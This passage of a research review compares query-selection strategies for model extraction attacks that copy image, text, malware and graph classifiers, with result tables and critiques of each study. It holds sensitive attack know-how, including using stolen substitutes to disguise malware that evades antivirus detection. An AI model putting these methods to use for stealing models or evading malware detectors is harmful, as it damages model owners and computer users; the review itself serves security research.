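At 10,000 queries, the only budget the two studies share, DFAL and the combination are level and k-center is 0.4 points behind. At 2,500, the two rules that use DFAL gain about twice as much as k-center. This is surprising, since an early substitute's boundary should be a poor guide to the victim's. But random selection reached only 16% to 41% agreement at that budget, so a rule could gain a lot and still produce a poor copy.

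Some of the figures also look doubtful. The thesis reports that the combination scored 62.32% at 2,500 queries and 78.45% at 5,000 against both VGG16 and VGG19 on MNIST. Two different victims are unlikely to match to two decimal places at both budgets, so one victim's pair of scores may be a copying error. The combination's lead over DFAL at 5,000 queries depends heavily on MNIST, where it is 9 to 10 points for these two victims and for ResNet101. None of the agreement scores have error bars.

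A later study found the opposite pattern, with almost no average gain at small budgets and a clear gain from 10,000 queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, used a slightly modified version of the DFAL and k-center filter against three CIFAR-10 victims that returned hard labels. Their pool held 45,000 artificial images that a diffusion model had generated to resemble the victim's data. The substitute was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the change in agreement, in points, compared with random selection from the same pool:

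| Victim | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, a small network | −1.77 | −0.16 | +3.28 | +1.23 |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | +1.92 | +3.14 | +5.15 | +2.60 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | +1.08 | −2.15 | +4.98 | +4.46 |

The average gain is 0.4 points at 1,000 queries, 0.3 at 5,000, 4.5 at 10,000 and 2.8 at 20,000. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, the seed set is too small for the substitute to learn which images are valuable. That is plausible but doesn't explain why Schmidl saw the largest gains at 2,500 queries. The starting points may matter, because with 1,000 random queries, the pretrained substitutes of Oliynyk and colleagues already agreed with the victim on about 66% of test images and so had less room for quick improvement than Schmidl's.

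With 10,000 queries, the filter sometimes beat querying the whole pool. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 selected images gave 78.55% agreement, while all 45,000 gave 77.28%. For the pretrained victim, the figures were 75.61% and 74.00%. The full pool includes every selected image, so the selected ones can't contain more information, but the pool may have held many easy images that diluted the useful ones. Substitutes trained on random selections agreed with the victims on 89% to 98% of held-out artificial images, but on only 66% to 79% of real test images.

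Another possibility is that results vary by several points from run to run. Against the pretrained victim, random selection scored 72.14% with 5,000 queries, 70.63% with 10,000 and 69.16% with 20,000. Part of the filter's 4.46-point gain at 20,000 may therefore come from an unusually low score for random selection. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test DFAL or k-center alone, so their experiment supports using the filter over random selection but doesn't show whether combining the two rules is better than using one.

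### Repeated runs and the choice of seed

In *Decreasing Model Stealing Querying for Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Psathas compared selection rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 queries. The attacker picked from the victim's own training images, without their labels, and both models were small convolutional networks. Psathas repeated each experiment five times and measured accuracy instead of agreement.

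The rules included entropy, margin and least confidence, along with two ways of spreading out the batch. The "uniform" rule picks equal numbers of images from each class that the substitute predicts. The "clustering" rule picks the images whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of earlier queries, which closely resembles Pal and colleagues' use of k-center. To combine rules, Psathas shortlists the images with the highest entropy and then applies the uniform or clustering rule to the shortlist.

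Every rule beat random selection on both data sets. The three uncertainty rules performed about equally well, and clustering was slightly better than entropy. Entropy with clustering did best, closely followed by entropy with the uniform rule. Combining entropy, clustering and the uniform rule was worse than either pair. Psathas suggests that the two ways of spreading out the batch interfere with each other.

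This supports combining a boundary rule with a coverage rule, and the repeated runs make it less likely that the ranking came from one lucky run. But the thesis shows the results only as graphs, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The copy reached only 62.52% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, even when the attack used all 60,000 training images as queries. Since substitutes in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments matched their victim on over 93% of test images from the same data set, something other than the choice of queries was probably limiting this copy's accuracy.

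Psathas also tested a way to choose the seed set. The attacker runs the untrained substitute on the pool, groups its predictions with k-means, and queries the images farthest from the cluster centres. This did better than a random seed on Fashion-MNIST but worse on MNIST. The mixed result is not surprising, because an untrained substitute's predictions contain no information from the victim. Using more clusters helped on both data sets.

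With 10,000 total queries and entropy selection, seed sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images led to similar final accuracy. This suggests Pal and colleagues' choice of a 10% seed mattered little, although their attacker used a less suitable pool. It also means replacing up to 4,000 entropy-selected queries with random ones did little harm, so entropy's advantage over random selection may have been small by that point.

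### Image sets with more classes

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested selection rules on harder image sets. Its ResNet-34 victims classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Caltech-256 (everyday objects in 256 classes) and CUBS-200 (200 bird species). The attacker had 30,000 hard-label queries and a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It set aside 10% of the queries for validation and sent the rest in ten rounds of 2,700.

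The attack uses an ensemble of five pretrained networks instead of a single substitute: AlexNet, ResNet-34, DenseNet121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2. The main selection rule averages their probabilities and picks the images for which the average has the highest entropy. This can reveal uncertainty that no single network's output shows. If three networks give "truck" a probability of 1 and the other two give "car" a probability of 1, each network's entropy is zero, but the average is (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.67. A second rule compares only the networks' top classes and picks the images for which these differ most.

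The table shows agreement in percent. It includes Black-Box Dissector, an earlier attack for hard labels that is based on erasing parts of images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| Entropy | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| K-center | 75.71 | 42.77 | 61.19 | 37.68 |
| Black-Box Dissector | 82.14 | 15.37 | 63.61 | 39.07 |
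| Black-Box Dissector with k-center | 80.84 | 13.38 | 66.34 | 48.46 |
| Ensemble entropy | 82.97 | 49.90 | 64.92 | 41.68 |
| Ensemble entropy with k-center | 82.64 | 50.44 | 69.65 | 50.17 |

With a single substitute, entropy did worse than random selection on all four data sets, by almost 5 points on the last two. K-center was about level with random selection on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, 0.8 points ahead on CUBS-200 and 1.2 points behind on CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues had found k-center 1.4 points ahead of random selection on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, although random selection scored almost the same in both studies (76.82% and 76.88%). Jindal and colleagues did not test DFAL or its combination with k-center.

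Combining methods helped most clearly on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200, shown in the last two columns. Adding k-center to ensemble entropy raised agreement by 4.7 points on Caltech-256 and 8.5 points on CUBS-200, but changed it by less than 1 point on the two CIFAR sets. Adding it to Black-Box Dissector, a different attack, raised agreement by 2.7 points on Caltech-256 and 9.4 points on CUBS-200, but lowered it on both CIFAR sets. The gains on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200 are much larger than the standard error.

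It is less clear what Caltech-256 and CUBS-200 have in common. Jindal and colleagues attribute the gain on CUBS-200 to the subtle differences between bird species, but that doesn't fit Caltech-256, whose classes are mostly easy to tell apart. The number of classes might matter, because a batch of uncertain images can miss more boundaries when there are more classes. But CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and k-center added almost nothing there. CIFAR images are tiny, and their low resolution may limit what the attacker can learn from more varied queries. Testing these explanations would require changing the number of classes while keeping the images the same.

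The ensemble's large lead over random selection is weaker evidence about how to choose queries, because the random, entropy and k-center attacks train a single ResNet-34, while the ensemble's score comes from a majority vote of five networks. It is fairer to compare random selection with the ResNet-34 inside the ensemble, which trained on the ensemble's queries. Its best agreement was 1.6 points below random selection on CIFAR-10, and between 0.8 and 2.3 points above it on the other data sets. The EfficientNet alone reached 87.12% on CIFAR-10, higher than the whole ensemble. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore seems to come from its networks. The ensemble attacks with and without k-center use the same five networks, so k-center's gains on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200 are better evidence about selection.

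## Do the findings hold for text, malware and graph classifiers?

Careful selection also beats random selection on text and graph classifiers, but the selection rules rank differently than they do on images. In tests by Pal and colleagues, entropy barely beat random selection on images but nearly matched k-center on text. On two graphs, k-center scored 10 and 20 points below random selection, while k-means, another coverage method, came first. Malware detectors must hardly ever flag a harmless file, and this requirement affects both which boundary the attacker should sample and how to interpret a high agreement score.

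### Text classifiers

Pal and colleagues attacked three text classifiers. Two, trained on the MR and IMDB data sets, label film reviews as positive or negative. The third, trained on AG News, sorts news stories by topic. The attacker picked queries from 80,000 passages of WikiText-2 and received only hard labels. The victim and substitute were convolutional networks of the same design, but the victim started with pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), while the substitute learned its own.

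The table shows agreement in percent:

| Data set | Rule | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Random | 76.45 | 78.24 | 79.46 | 81.33 | 82.36 |
| MR | Entropy | 77.19 | 80.39 | 81.24 | 84.15 | 83.49 |
| MR | K-center | 77.12 | 81.24 | 81.96 | 83.95 | 83.96 |
| IMDB | Random | 71.67 | 78.79 | 74.70 | 80.71 | 79.23 |
| IMDB | Entropy | 73.48 | 78.12 | 81.78 | 82.10 | 82.17 |
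| IMDB | K-center | 77.67 | 78.96 | 80.24 | 81.58 | 82.90 |
| AG News | Random | 74.51 | 80.39 | 82.76 | 83.97 | 84.20 |
| AG News | Entropy | 75.47 | 82.08 | 83.47 | 84.96 | 87.04 |
| AG News | K-center | 75.87 | 79.63 | 84.21 | 84.97 | 85.96 |

K-center scores highest in nine of the 15 settings and entropy in the other six. Pal and colleagues conclude that k-center is the best rule for text, but its lead over entropy is tiny. The average gain over random selection is 2.1 points for k-center and 1.9 for entropy. In two of the 15 settings, the winner leads by less than a tenth of a point.

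These scores also come from single runs. Random selection's score on IMDB drops by 4 points when the budget rises from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, which is more likely to be bad luck than an effect of the larger budget. That low score produces entropy's largest gain, 7.1 points. Without that setting, the average gains fall to 1.9 points for k-center and 1.5 for entropy.

K-center and entropy may score alike on film reviews because k-center partly acts as a boundary method there. With only two classes, it spreads its picks along a single line of probabilities from 0 to 1. If the substitute gives one class a probability of at least 0.9 for nine passages in ten, a random batch of 1,400 would contain about 140 of the less certain passages. A batch spread evenly along the line would contain about 1,120, because 80% of the line lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The film-review results are therefore weak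 evidence that coverage is better than boundary sampling.

It is harder to explain why entropy did better on text than on images. With two classes there is only one boundary, so a batch of uncertain passages can't miss any others. But entropy also did well on AG News, which has four classes, gaining 1.4 points on average compared with 1.0 for k-center. Near-copies may be rarer among text passages than among photographs.

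The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of queries. In another test, Pal and colleagues queried the victim with the whole pool and switched the substitute from a convolutional network to a recurrent one, which reads the words in order. When the victim was also recurrent, agreement rose by 4.3 points on MR, 3.2 on IMDB and 2.1 on AG News. When the victim was convolutional, agreement fell by about 1 point on both MR and IMDB and rose by 2.6 on AG News.

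### Combining rules on text

Pal and colleagues didn't test DFAL or the combined filter on text classifiers because DeepFool is hard to adapt to text. DeepFool makes small changes to an input, and words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

This may be less of an obstacle for choosing queries than for fooling a classifier, because DFAL never sends the altered input to the victim. An attacker could run DeepFool on the word vectors without turning the result back into words. The distances might be unreliable, though, because the substitute learns new word vectors each time the attacker retrains it.

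An entropy shortlist followed by k-center would avoid DeepFool altogether, but with two classes k-center can barely tell the shortlisted passages apart.

*Query-efficient model extraction for text classification model in a hard label setting* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures diversity by meaning, which should avoid this problem because two passages can get the same probabilities and still be about different things. The attacker fine-tunes BERT, a pretrained language model, on the victim's hard labels. It chooses queries from public text by combining this diversity measure with class-balanced uncertainty sampling.

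If an attacker selects the most uncertain passages by entropy alone, and most uncertain passages lean towards "positive", the batch may contain few that lean towards "negative". Class balancing prevents this by taking uncertain passages from each predicted class.

Peng and colleagues report higher accuracy with fewer queries than existing attacks. They tested tight and moderate query budgets, and substitutes that did and didn't share the victim's architecture. The reported gain is for the whole attack, so some of it may come from BERT rather than the selection rule. Marich's lead on a BERT news classifier is no firmer evidence, since it could be due to chance.

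MeaeQ, another attack on text models, relies on coverage. It clusters the possible queries to remove redundant ones, according to *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

### Malware detectors and false positives

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags as malware. Even a rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 harmless files. *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2022) therefore compares the substitute and victim at fixed false-positive rates, usually 1% or lower.

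Such a limit can move the decision boundary away from the files that entropy sampling picks. With two classes, entropy is highest when the substitute gives a file a 0.5 probability of being malware. If the attacker has to raise the substitute's cut-off to 0.9 to meet the limit, files near 0.9 become the ones whose classification is most in doubt. Their entropy is only 0.33, compared with 0.69 at 0.5, so entropy sampling would rank them low. An attacker could instead choose the files closest to the new cut-off.

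Rigaki and Garcia attacked three published malware classifiers and four antivirus products, all of which returned only "malware" or "benign". They compared four ways of choosing queries:

- Random selection.
- Entropy.
- Entropy with k-medoids: shortlist the 10,000 files with the highest entropy, group them into as many clusters as there are queries to send, and query the file at the centre of each.
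- Entropy with dropout: run each file through the substitute 20 times with different parts of the network switched off, average the predictions, and pick the files for which the average has the highest entropy.

The k-medoids version resembles the DFAL and k-center filter, but it compares the files' own features instead of the substitute's predictions. It can therefore distinguish an installer from a video player even when the substitute assigns both a probability of 0.5. The dropout version resembles Jindal and colleagues' ensemble but takes less compute, because it gets varied predictions from a single network.

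The attacker's pool also resembled the victim's data much more closely than ImageNet photographs resemble traffic signs. The pool for the classifier trained on Ember, a public collection of file features, was about 200,000 unlabelled entries from the same collection. The pool for the antivirus products, which need actual files to scan, was about 140,000 program files. About 83% of these were malware, taken from the ten largest families in Rigaki and Garcia's own collection. Files from one family often share code, so this pool may have contained many near-copies, and spreading queries out should help most in a pool like that.

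Rigaki and Garcia's best substitutes agreed with the published classifiers on 97.8% to 99% of test files. Against the antivirus products, agreement was at least 97% with at most 4,000 queries. With a budget of 4,000, the attacker used 800 queries for validation and 400 for the seed set, and picked the other 2,800 with the selection rule.

Agreement this high is less impressive than it would be on images. Suppose the victim and the substitute each flag 1% of harmless files and 95% of malware. They can disagree on at most 2% of the harmless files and 10% of the malware, so on a test set with equal numbers of each, they agree on at least 94% of files. Any two detectors with these rates would agree at least that often, even if neither copied the other.

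Agreement may also have been higher because the best substitute against the published classifiers was a network that takes a file's true label as an extra input. In the example above, a rule that just repeated the true label would agree with the victim on 97% of files. Rigaki and Garcia argue that attackers would have these labels, but acknowledge that a network that needs them can't serve as a malware detector.

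In the attacks on antivirus products, the best substitute was also trained on labelled files that the attacker never sent to the victim. The victim's answers got 80% of the total weight in training. With 3,200 answers and 320,000 extra files, each answer would count 400 times as much as an extra file. Training on extra files lets an attacker use large public collections that contain only file features, which an antivirus product can't scan. Because the high agreement scores reflect the whole attack, including the extra files, they don't show that one selection rule is better than another.

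Close agreement on ordinary files also didn't guarantee that malware would evade detection. Rigaki and Garcia used the substitutes to disguise malware. Most substitutes produced files that evaded two of the antivirus products more than 40% of the time, but none did very well against the other two.

### Three scores for each graph node

In a graph, the inputs are connected. For example, the nodes might be research papers and the edges the citations between them. A graph neural network classifies each node using its features and its neighbours' features, so the answer to one query may also help the substitute classify nearby nodes.

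Wang and colleagues take account of these connections in their attack, CEGA. After each query, it ranks the remaining nodes in three ways:

- Representativeness is a node's PageRank, which is high when other high-ranking nodes link to it.
- Uncertainty is the entropy of the substitute's prediction.
- Diversity comes from grouping the queried nodes into clusters, one per class, and comparing the remaining nodes with those clusters.

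The attacker queries the node with the best weighted average of the three ranks. The weights change as the attack goes on. In round t they are:

- representativeness: 0.2 + 0.6e^(−0.3t)
- uncertainty: 0.2 + 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3t))
- diversity: 0.2(1 − e^(−t))

PageRank doesn't depend on the substitute, so Wang and colleagues rely on it more while the substitute is still inaccurate. In the first round, the weights are 0.64 for representativeness, 0.36 for uncertainty and 0.13 for diversity. Uncertainty has the largest weight from the third round, and by the tenth the weights are 0.23, 0.77 and 0.20. An attack on a graph with five classes has 90 rounds, so CEGA chooses queries mainly by entropy in most of them.

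Wang and colleagues tested CEGA on six graphs of co-authors, citations and products bought together. The seed set contained two nodes from each class, and the total budget was 20 nodes per class. Starting with nodes from every class avoids the problem of missing classes, but the attacker needs to know something about the classes in advance.

The table shows average agreement in percent. AGE is an earlier active-learning rule for graphs that also combines scores using changing weights. The last three columns each show CEGA with one of its scores removed.

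| Graph | Queries | Random | AGE | CEGA | No PageRank | No entropy | No diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 300 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 100 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 |
| Amazon-Computer | 200 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Amazon-Photo | 160 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 95.3 |
| Cora-Full | 1,400 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
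| DBLP | 100 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 65.1 | 78.6 |

CEGA beat random selection on all six graphs, by 2.9 points on average. It beat AGE on five of them, but its average lead across all six was only 0.9 points, and AGE's scores varied by more than 2 points between runs on two of the graphs. CEGA also beat two versions of GRAIN, a method that selects a varied set of influential nodes, on every graph.

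Removing entropy lowered agreement the most, by 4.8 points on average and by 13.4 on DBLP. Without it, the attack did worse than random selection on three of the six graphs. Removing PageRank lowered agreement by 1.5 points on average. Removing diversity made almost no difference, and the scores rose slightly on Cora-Full and DBLP.

Coverage may still help on graphs despite this result. CEGA queries one node at a time and updates the substitute after each answer, so it can't fill a batch with near-copies, which makes a diversity score less necessary. The score also has only about a sixth of the total weight for most of the attack.

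The diversity score is also a poor measure of coverage. As printed, it gives 80% of its weight to closeness to the centre of a cluster of queried nodes, and only 20% to being in a cluster with few queries. A node at the centre of the most heavily queried cluster can score 0.8, while a remote node in the least queried cluster, which k-center would favour, can score as little as 0.2.

Wang and colleagues argue that diversity makes the results more stable. The standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points with diversity and 0.7 without it on Amazon-Computer, and 0.9 and 1.4 on DBLP. With only five runs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

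### K-means with very few queries

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* selects queries by coverage alone, using the k-means attack described earlier. After the victim labels the chosen nodes, the attacker trains only a small classifier on top of the encoder used to compute the clustering distances.

With 100 queries, this beat random selection on all five larger graphs, by an average of 3.9 percentage points of agreement. Agreement rose from 77.0% to 82.7% on Reddit, from 74.5% to 79.2% on CS, from 87.8% to 92.7% on Physics, from 87.8% to 89.8% on Photo and from 71.4% to 73.6% on WikiCS.

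The same paper compares k-means with other rules on three graphs. The next table shows agreement in percent. The random-selection and k-means scores come from the paper's main experiments, which appear to use the same settings (100 queries on Physics and CS, and 10 on Cora). Herding picks nodes whose average stays close to the average of the whole pool.

| Rule | Physics | CS | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
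| Random | 87.8 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Entropy | 54.1 | 58.1 | 34.6 |
| Margin | 83.4 | 76.1 | 54.0 |
| K-center | 77.8 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| Herding | 87.8 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| K-means | 92.7 | 79.2 | above 65.4 |

K-means and k-center are both coverage methods, but their scores differ by 15 points on Physics and 24 on CS. K-center may have used much of a small query budget on outliers, whereas k-means and herding tend to select typical nodes.

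Typical nodes are useful here because the attacker's graph comes from the same data set as the victim's, so the victim's data is probably dense where the pool is dense. An attacker with an unrelated pool can't assume this. K-means also didn't start with a randomly chosen seed set that covered the dense regions, whereas k-medoids did in Sener and Savarese's tests.

Entropy did worst on Physics and Cora, and second worst on CS, although it was the most important part of CEGA. The two attacks use it in very different conditions. CEGA starts with examples of every class, updates the substitute after each query and adds PageRank to avoid obscure nodes. With only 10 or 100 queries in total, a substitute may be too inaccurate for its uncertainty to be useful for choosing queries. Margin did far better than entropy on all three graphs, perhaps because entropy favours nodes that the substitute can't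 place in any class.

According to the paper, the benefit of k-means grew as the budget shrank. One reason is that a very small random sample may miss some classes. Over 100 runs on CS, small query sets chosen by k-means included more classes than random sets did, but the difference disappeared as the budget grew.

With only 10 queries, the gains depended on the substitute. When the attacker copied one type of graph network trained on Cora, k-means raised agreement from 56.3% to 69.6% with the best substitute, and by 4.1 and 5.0 points with two other types. Each figure is an average of just three runs.

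CEGA shows the opposite trend at first, with its lead over the other rules growing as the budget rises from 2 nodes per class to between 10 and 15. This is partly because every rule starts with the same kind of seed set of two nodes per class, so none can have a real lead at the smallest budget.

When the victim changed 10% of its answers at random, k-means still beat random selection by 4.2 points on average across the five larger graphs. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance, so wrong answers can spoil the training data but can't misdirect the choice of queries the way they did in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' boundary search.

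However, query selection explains only part of the attack's success. The paper reports 91% accuracy on Physics with 100 queries, where an earlier attack needed about 5,000. But 100 random queries gave 89.9% when the attacker trained the whole network instead of just the small classifier. On Reddit, the random encoder raised agreement by 30 points, over five times as much as k-means did.

### Missing comparisons

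The final table summarises the text and graph experiments that measured agreement on the whole test set. Gains are average points over random selection, and "not tested" means the experiment in that row didn't include that kind of rule. No row has both a single rule and a combination, so these scores can't show whether combining rules beats the best single one. Running k-means and entropy, each alone, on CEGA's six graphs with the same seed sets would provide one of the missing comparisons.

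| Task | Query budget | Best single strategy | Combined strategy | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, MR | 10,000–30,000 | K-center | not tested | 2.1 |
| Film reviews, IMDB | 10,000–30,000 | K-center | not tested | 3.3 |
| News stories, AG News | 10,000–30,000 | Entropy | not tested | 1.4 |
| Six graphs, CEGA | 100–1,400 | not tested | PageRank, entropy and diversity | 2.9 |
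| Five larger graphs, k-means attack | 100 | K-means | not tested | 3.9 |
| Cora citation graph, three substitutes | 10 | K-means | not tested | 4.1 to 13.3 |

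## What changes when queries are synthesised instead of picked from a pool?

An attacker who picks queries from a pool is limited to the inputs in it, and none of them may be close to the victim's boundary. Suppose the victim's output switches from "low" to "high" at 0.7, and the pool holds inputs at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After querying all three, the attacker knows only that the boundary is between 0.5 and 0.9. An attacker who can synthesise inputs can keep halving that interval by querying its midpoint.

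However, a pool of photographs provides variety, which an attacker who synthesises images has to create. Uniform noise worked badly for Pal and colleagues because the victim model rarely assigned it to some classes. Searching for the boundary can cause a similar problem, because a procedure that has found one good image may keep producing slight variations of it.

### From altered images to generators

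Early methods got their variety from real images. In 2017, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced Jacobian-based augmentation, which alters a small set of images like those the victim was trained on. The Jacobian measures how fast each of a network's outputs changes with each number in the input. The attacker computes it on the substitute, uses it to choose a small change to each image, and sends the altered images to the victim. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from 200 images when they ran this attack in *SAME*. Each altered image stays close to an original, so the queries are not much more varied than those 200.

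CloudLeak (Yu, Yang et al., 2020) queries the victim with adversarial examples that lie near the boundary, whereas DFAL alters images only to measure distances. CloudLeak seems to depend heavily on its starting images. In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) found no working public code for the attack, so they rebuilt it from its description. Their version, which might perform worse than the original, produced a CIFAR-10 substitute with 36% accuracy when it started from auxiliary images and 19% when it started from random noise.

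*Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME) and MAZE, both from 2021, need no starting images. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images on which the victim and the substitute disagree. The attacker then trains the substitute to agree with the victim on those images, and repeats both steps. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the victim's output would change if the image changed slightly, and has to estimate this with extra queries. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's tests, DFME used 9 to 10 million queries per victim.

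Images that cause disagreement need not be near either model's boundary. Suppose the attacker measures disagreement by summing the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the victim gives an image (0.95, 0.05) and the substitute gives it (0.05, 0.95), the total is 1.8, although both models are confident. If they give another image (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), they still predict different classes, but the total is only 0.08. A generator trained to maximise this total will favour the first image. This fits Biton Dor and Mirsky's description of DFME and MAZE as attacks that sample high-confidence regions.

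Some attackers avoid the boundary on purpose. *INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) chooses its first queries with a k-center rule and trains a substitute on the victim's answers. Like DFAL, it then measures how much each pool image must change to alter the substitute's answer, but it keeps the images that need the largest changes. It uses the victim's answers to these images to train a network that turns a class back into an image, then queries the victim with the network's images. The aim is to make queries that resemble the victim's training data, which is also why Knockoff Nets rewards certainty. The paper reports closer copies than those from earlier attacks, including Knockoff Nets and Pal and colleagues' attack.

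### Query Efficient Data Generation

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, argue that generators waste queries when they produce images that the substitute already classifies confidently, because the victim often gives the same answer. Their attack, QEDG, trains the generator with three losses:

- The class loss is the cross-entropy between the substitute's prediction and a class that the attacker assigned to the image in advance.
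- The harmony loss is the variance of the substitute's class probabilities, averaged over the images. It is low near the boundary.
- The diversity loss is lower when the images differ more from one another.

The generator minimises

class loss + α × harmony loss + β × diversity loss

with α = 5 and β = 0.7 in the MNIST tests. None of these losses depends on the victim's output, so training the generator uses no queries, and the attack works with hard labels.

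The harmony loss needs the other two because minimising it alone would push the generated images past the boundary between two classes, towards the places where all the classes meet. With ten classes, the variance is 0.09 for an image that the substitute is certain about, 0.04 for a tie between two classes, and 0 for a tie among all ten. The diversity loss is meant to spread the images along the rest of the boundary. Its printed formula rewards cosine similarity, which would make the images more alike, but this is probably a mistake because the text describes the opposite aim.

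QEDG also gets extra training data from the victim's answers. When the substitute agrees with the victim about an image, the attacker flips or rotates the image and assumes that the victim's label still applies. Pei and colleagues found that it usually does. Images on which the two models disagree count five times as much in training.

The table compares the accuracy of QEDG's substitutes with that of the best rival in the same tests. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

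| Data set | QEDG queries | QEDG accuracy | Rival's queries | Rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24% | 20,000 | 64.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 54.95% | 20,000 | 46.95% |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58% | 50,000 | 60.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86% | 50,000 | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32% | 2,000,000 | 20.17% |

QEDG won with fewer queries on all five data sets, but a pool of photographs still seems far better when the attacker has one. On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues report a consistency of 39.45%, using a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With ten equally common classes, that is about 45.5% agreement. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, 30,000 randomly drawn photographs gave 76.82% agreement. The victim models differed, but that is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap.

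Pei and colleagues tested their additions separately on CIFAR-10, keeping the class loss throughout. Adding the diversity loss raised accuracy substantially every time:

| Other additions in use | Without diversity | With diversity | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped and rotated copies | 31.9% | 41.9% | 10.0 |
| Harmony loss | 23.1% | 38.8% | 15.7 |
| Both | 31.2% | 43.8% | 12.6 |

The harmony loss, which targets the decision boundary, made little difference. Adding it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when the attack used only the copies, and by 2.0 points when it used only the diversity loss. When the attack already used both, adding the harmony loss raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Pei and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so changes this small could be due to chance.

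This ablation isolates the value of diversity, at least on one data set, and provides much weaker evidence for the boundary loss. But the diversity loss may mainly stop the generator from producing the same image repeatedly, which is less of a problem with a pool of photographs. The gain of 10 to 16 points here therefore doesn't mean that coverage sampling would help as much on a pool.

Pei and colleagues also prove a bound for victims that sometimes return the wrong class at random. If an active-learning attack needs q queries against a reliable victim, with a failure probability of at most δ, the bound for an unreliable one is

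8q ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2φ)²

where φ is the highest probability of a wrong answer for any input, which must be below one half. The failure probability also doubles. With q = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.1, that is about 124,000 queries. The bound applies to active learning generally, so it isn't evidence for either loss.

### Evolving queries towards the boundary

Biton Dor and Mirsky's attack, BAM, searches for the victim's boundary directly, without a generator or a substitute to guide it. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, it works as follows:

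1. Create 20,000 images of random noise and send them to the victim.
2. Keep the 6,000 images for which the victim's top probability is lowest.
3. Make about three copies of each, adding random noise to every pixel. The noise is at most a tenth of the range of that pixel's values in the current batch.
4. Send these 20,000 new images to the victim, and repeat from step 2.
5. After 30 rounds for Fashion-MNIST or 40 for CIFAR-10, train the substitute on all the images and answers.

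The attacker needs soft labels because hard labels don't reveal the top probability. Every step of the search uses queries, as in line search on simple models, but here the attacker also trains on the early images, which are often far from the boundary.

Selecting for a low top probability is biased towards points where several classes meet, as QEDG's harmony loss is. The top probability is about 0.5 on a boundary between two classes, and can fall to 0.33 where three meet and 0.1 where ten do. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed the images moving from two-class boundaries towards points where more classes meet. They see this as an advantage, because the images trace the boundary as they move.

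BAM produced more accurate substitutes than the next-best attack, Black-Box Ripper, while using far fewer queries:

| Data set | Victim's accuracy | BAM | BAM's queries | Black-Box Ripper | Its queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1% | 86.3% | 0.62 million | 83% | 410 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 74.6% | 0.82 million | 71% | 604 million |
| Ten monkey species | 90% | 73.5% | 1.41 million | 63% | 86 million |

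These budgets are still far larger than those of attacks that use a pool. Pal and colleagues reached 77.29% agreement on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 10,000 photographs. BAM used 82 times as many queries to reach a similar accuracy, although against a different victim model.

BAM and QEDG are hard to compare because their query budgets and labels differ so much. These differences matter a lot for DFME, which both papers tested. Its CIFAR-10 substitute was 12% accurate with 250,000 queries and hard labels in Pei and colleagues' tests, but 58% accurate with 10 million queries and soft labels in Biton Dor and Mirsky's.

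To test whether the boundary was responsible for BAM's success, Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed step 2, so that the attacker kept the images with the highest top probability. They also tried a half-and-half mixture. All three versions used about the same number of queries:

| Data set | Low confidence | High confidence | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.27% | 73.88% | 83.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.64% | 73.65% | 74.38% |
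| Ten monkey species | 73.50% | 68.30% | 60.66% |

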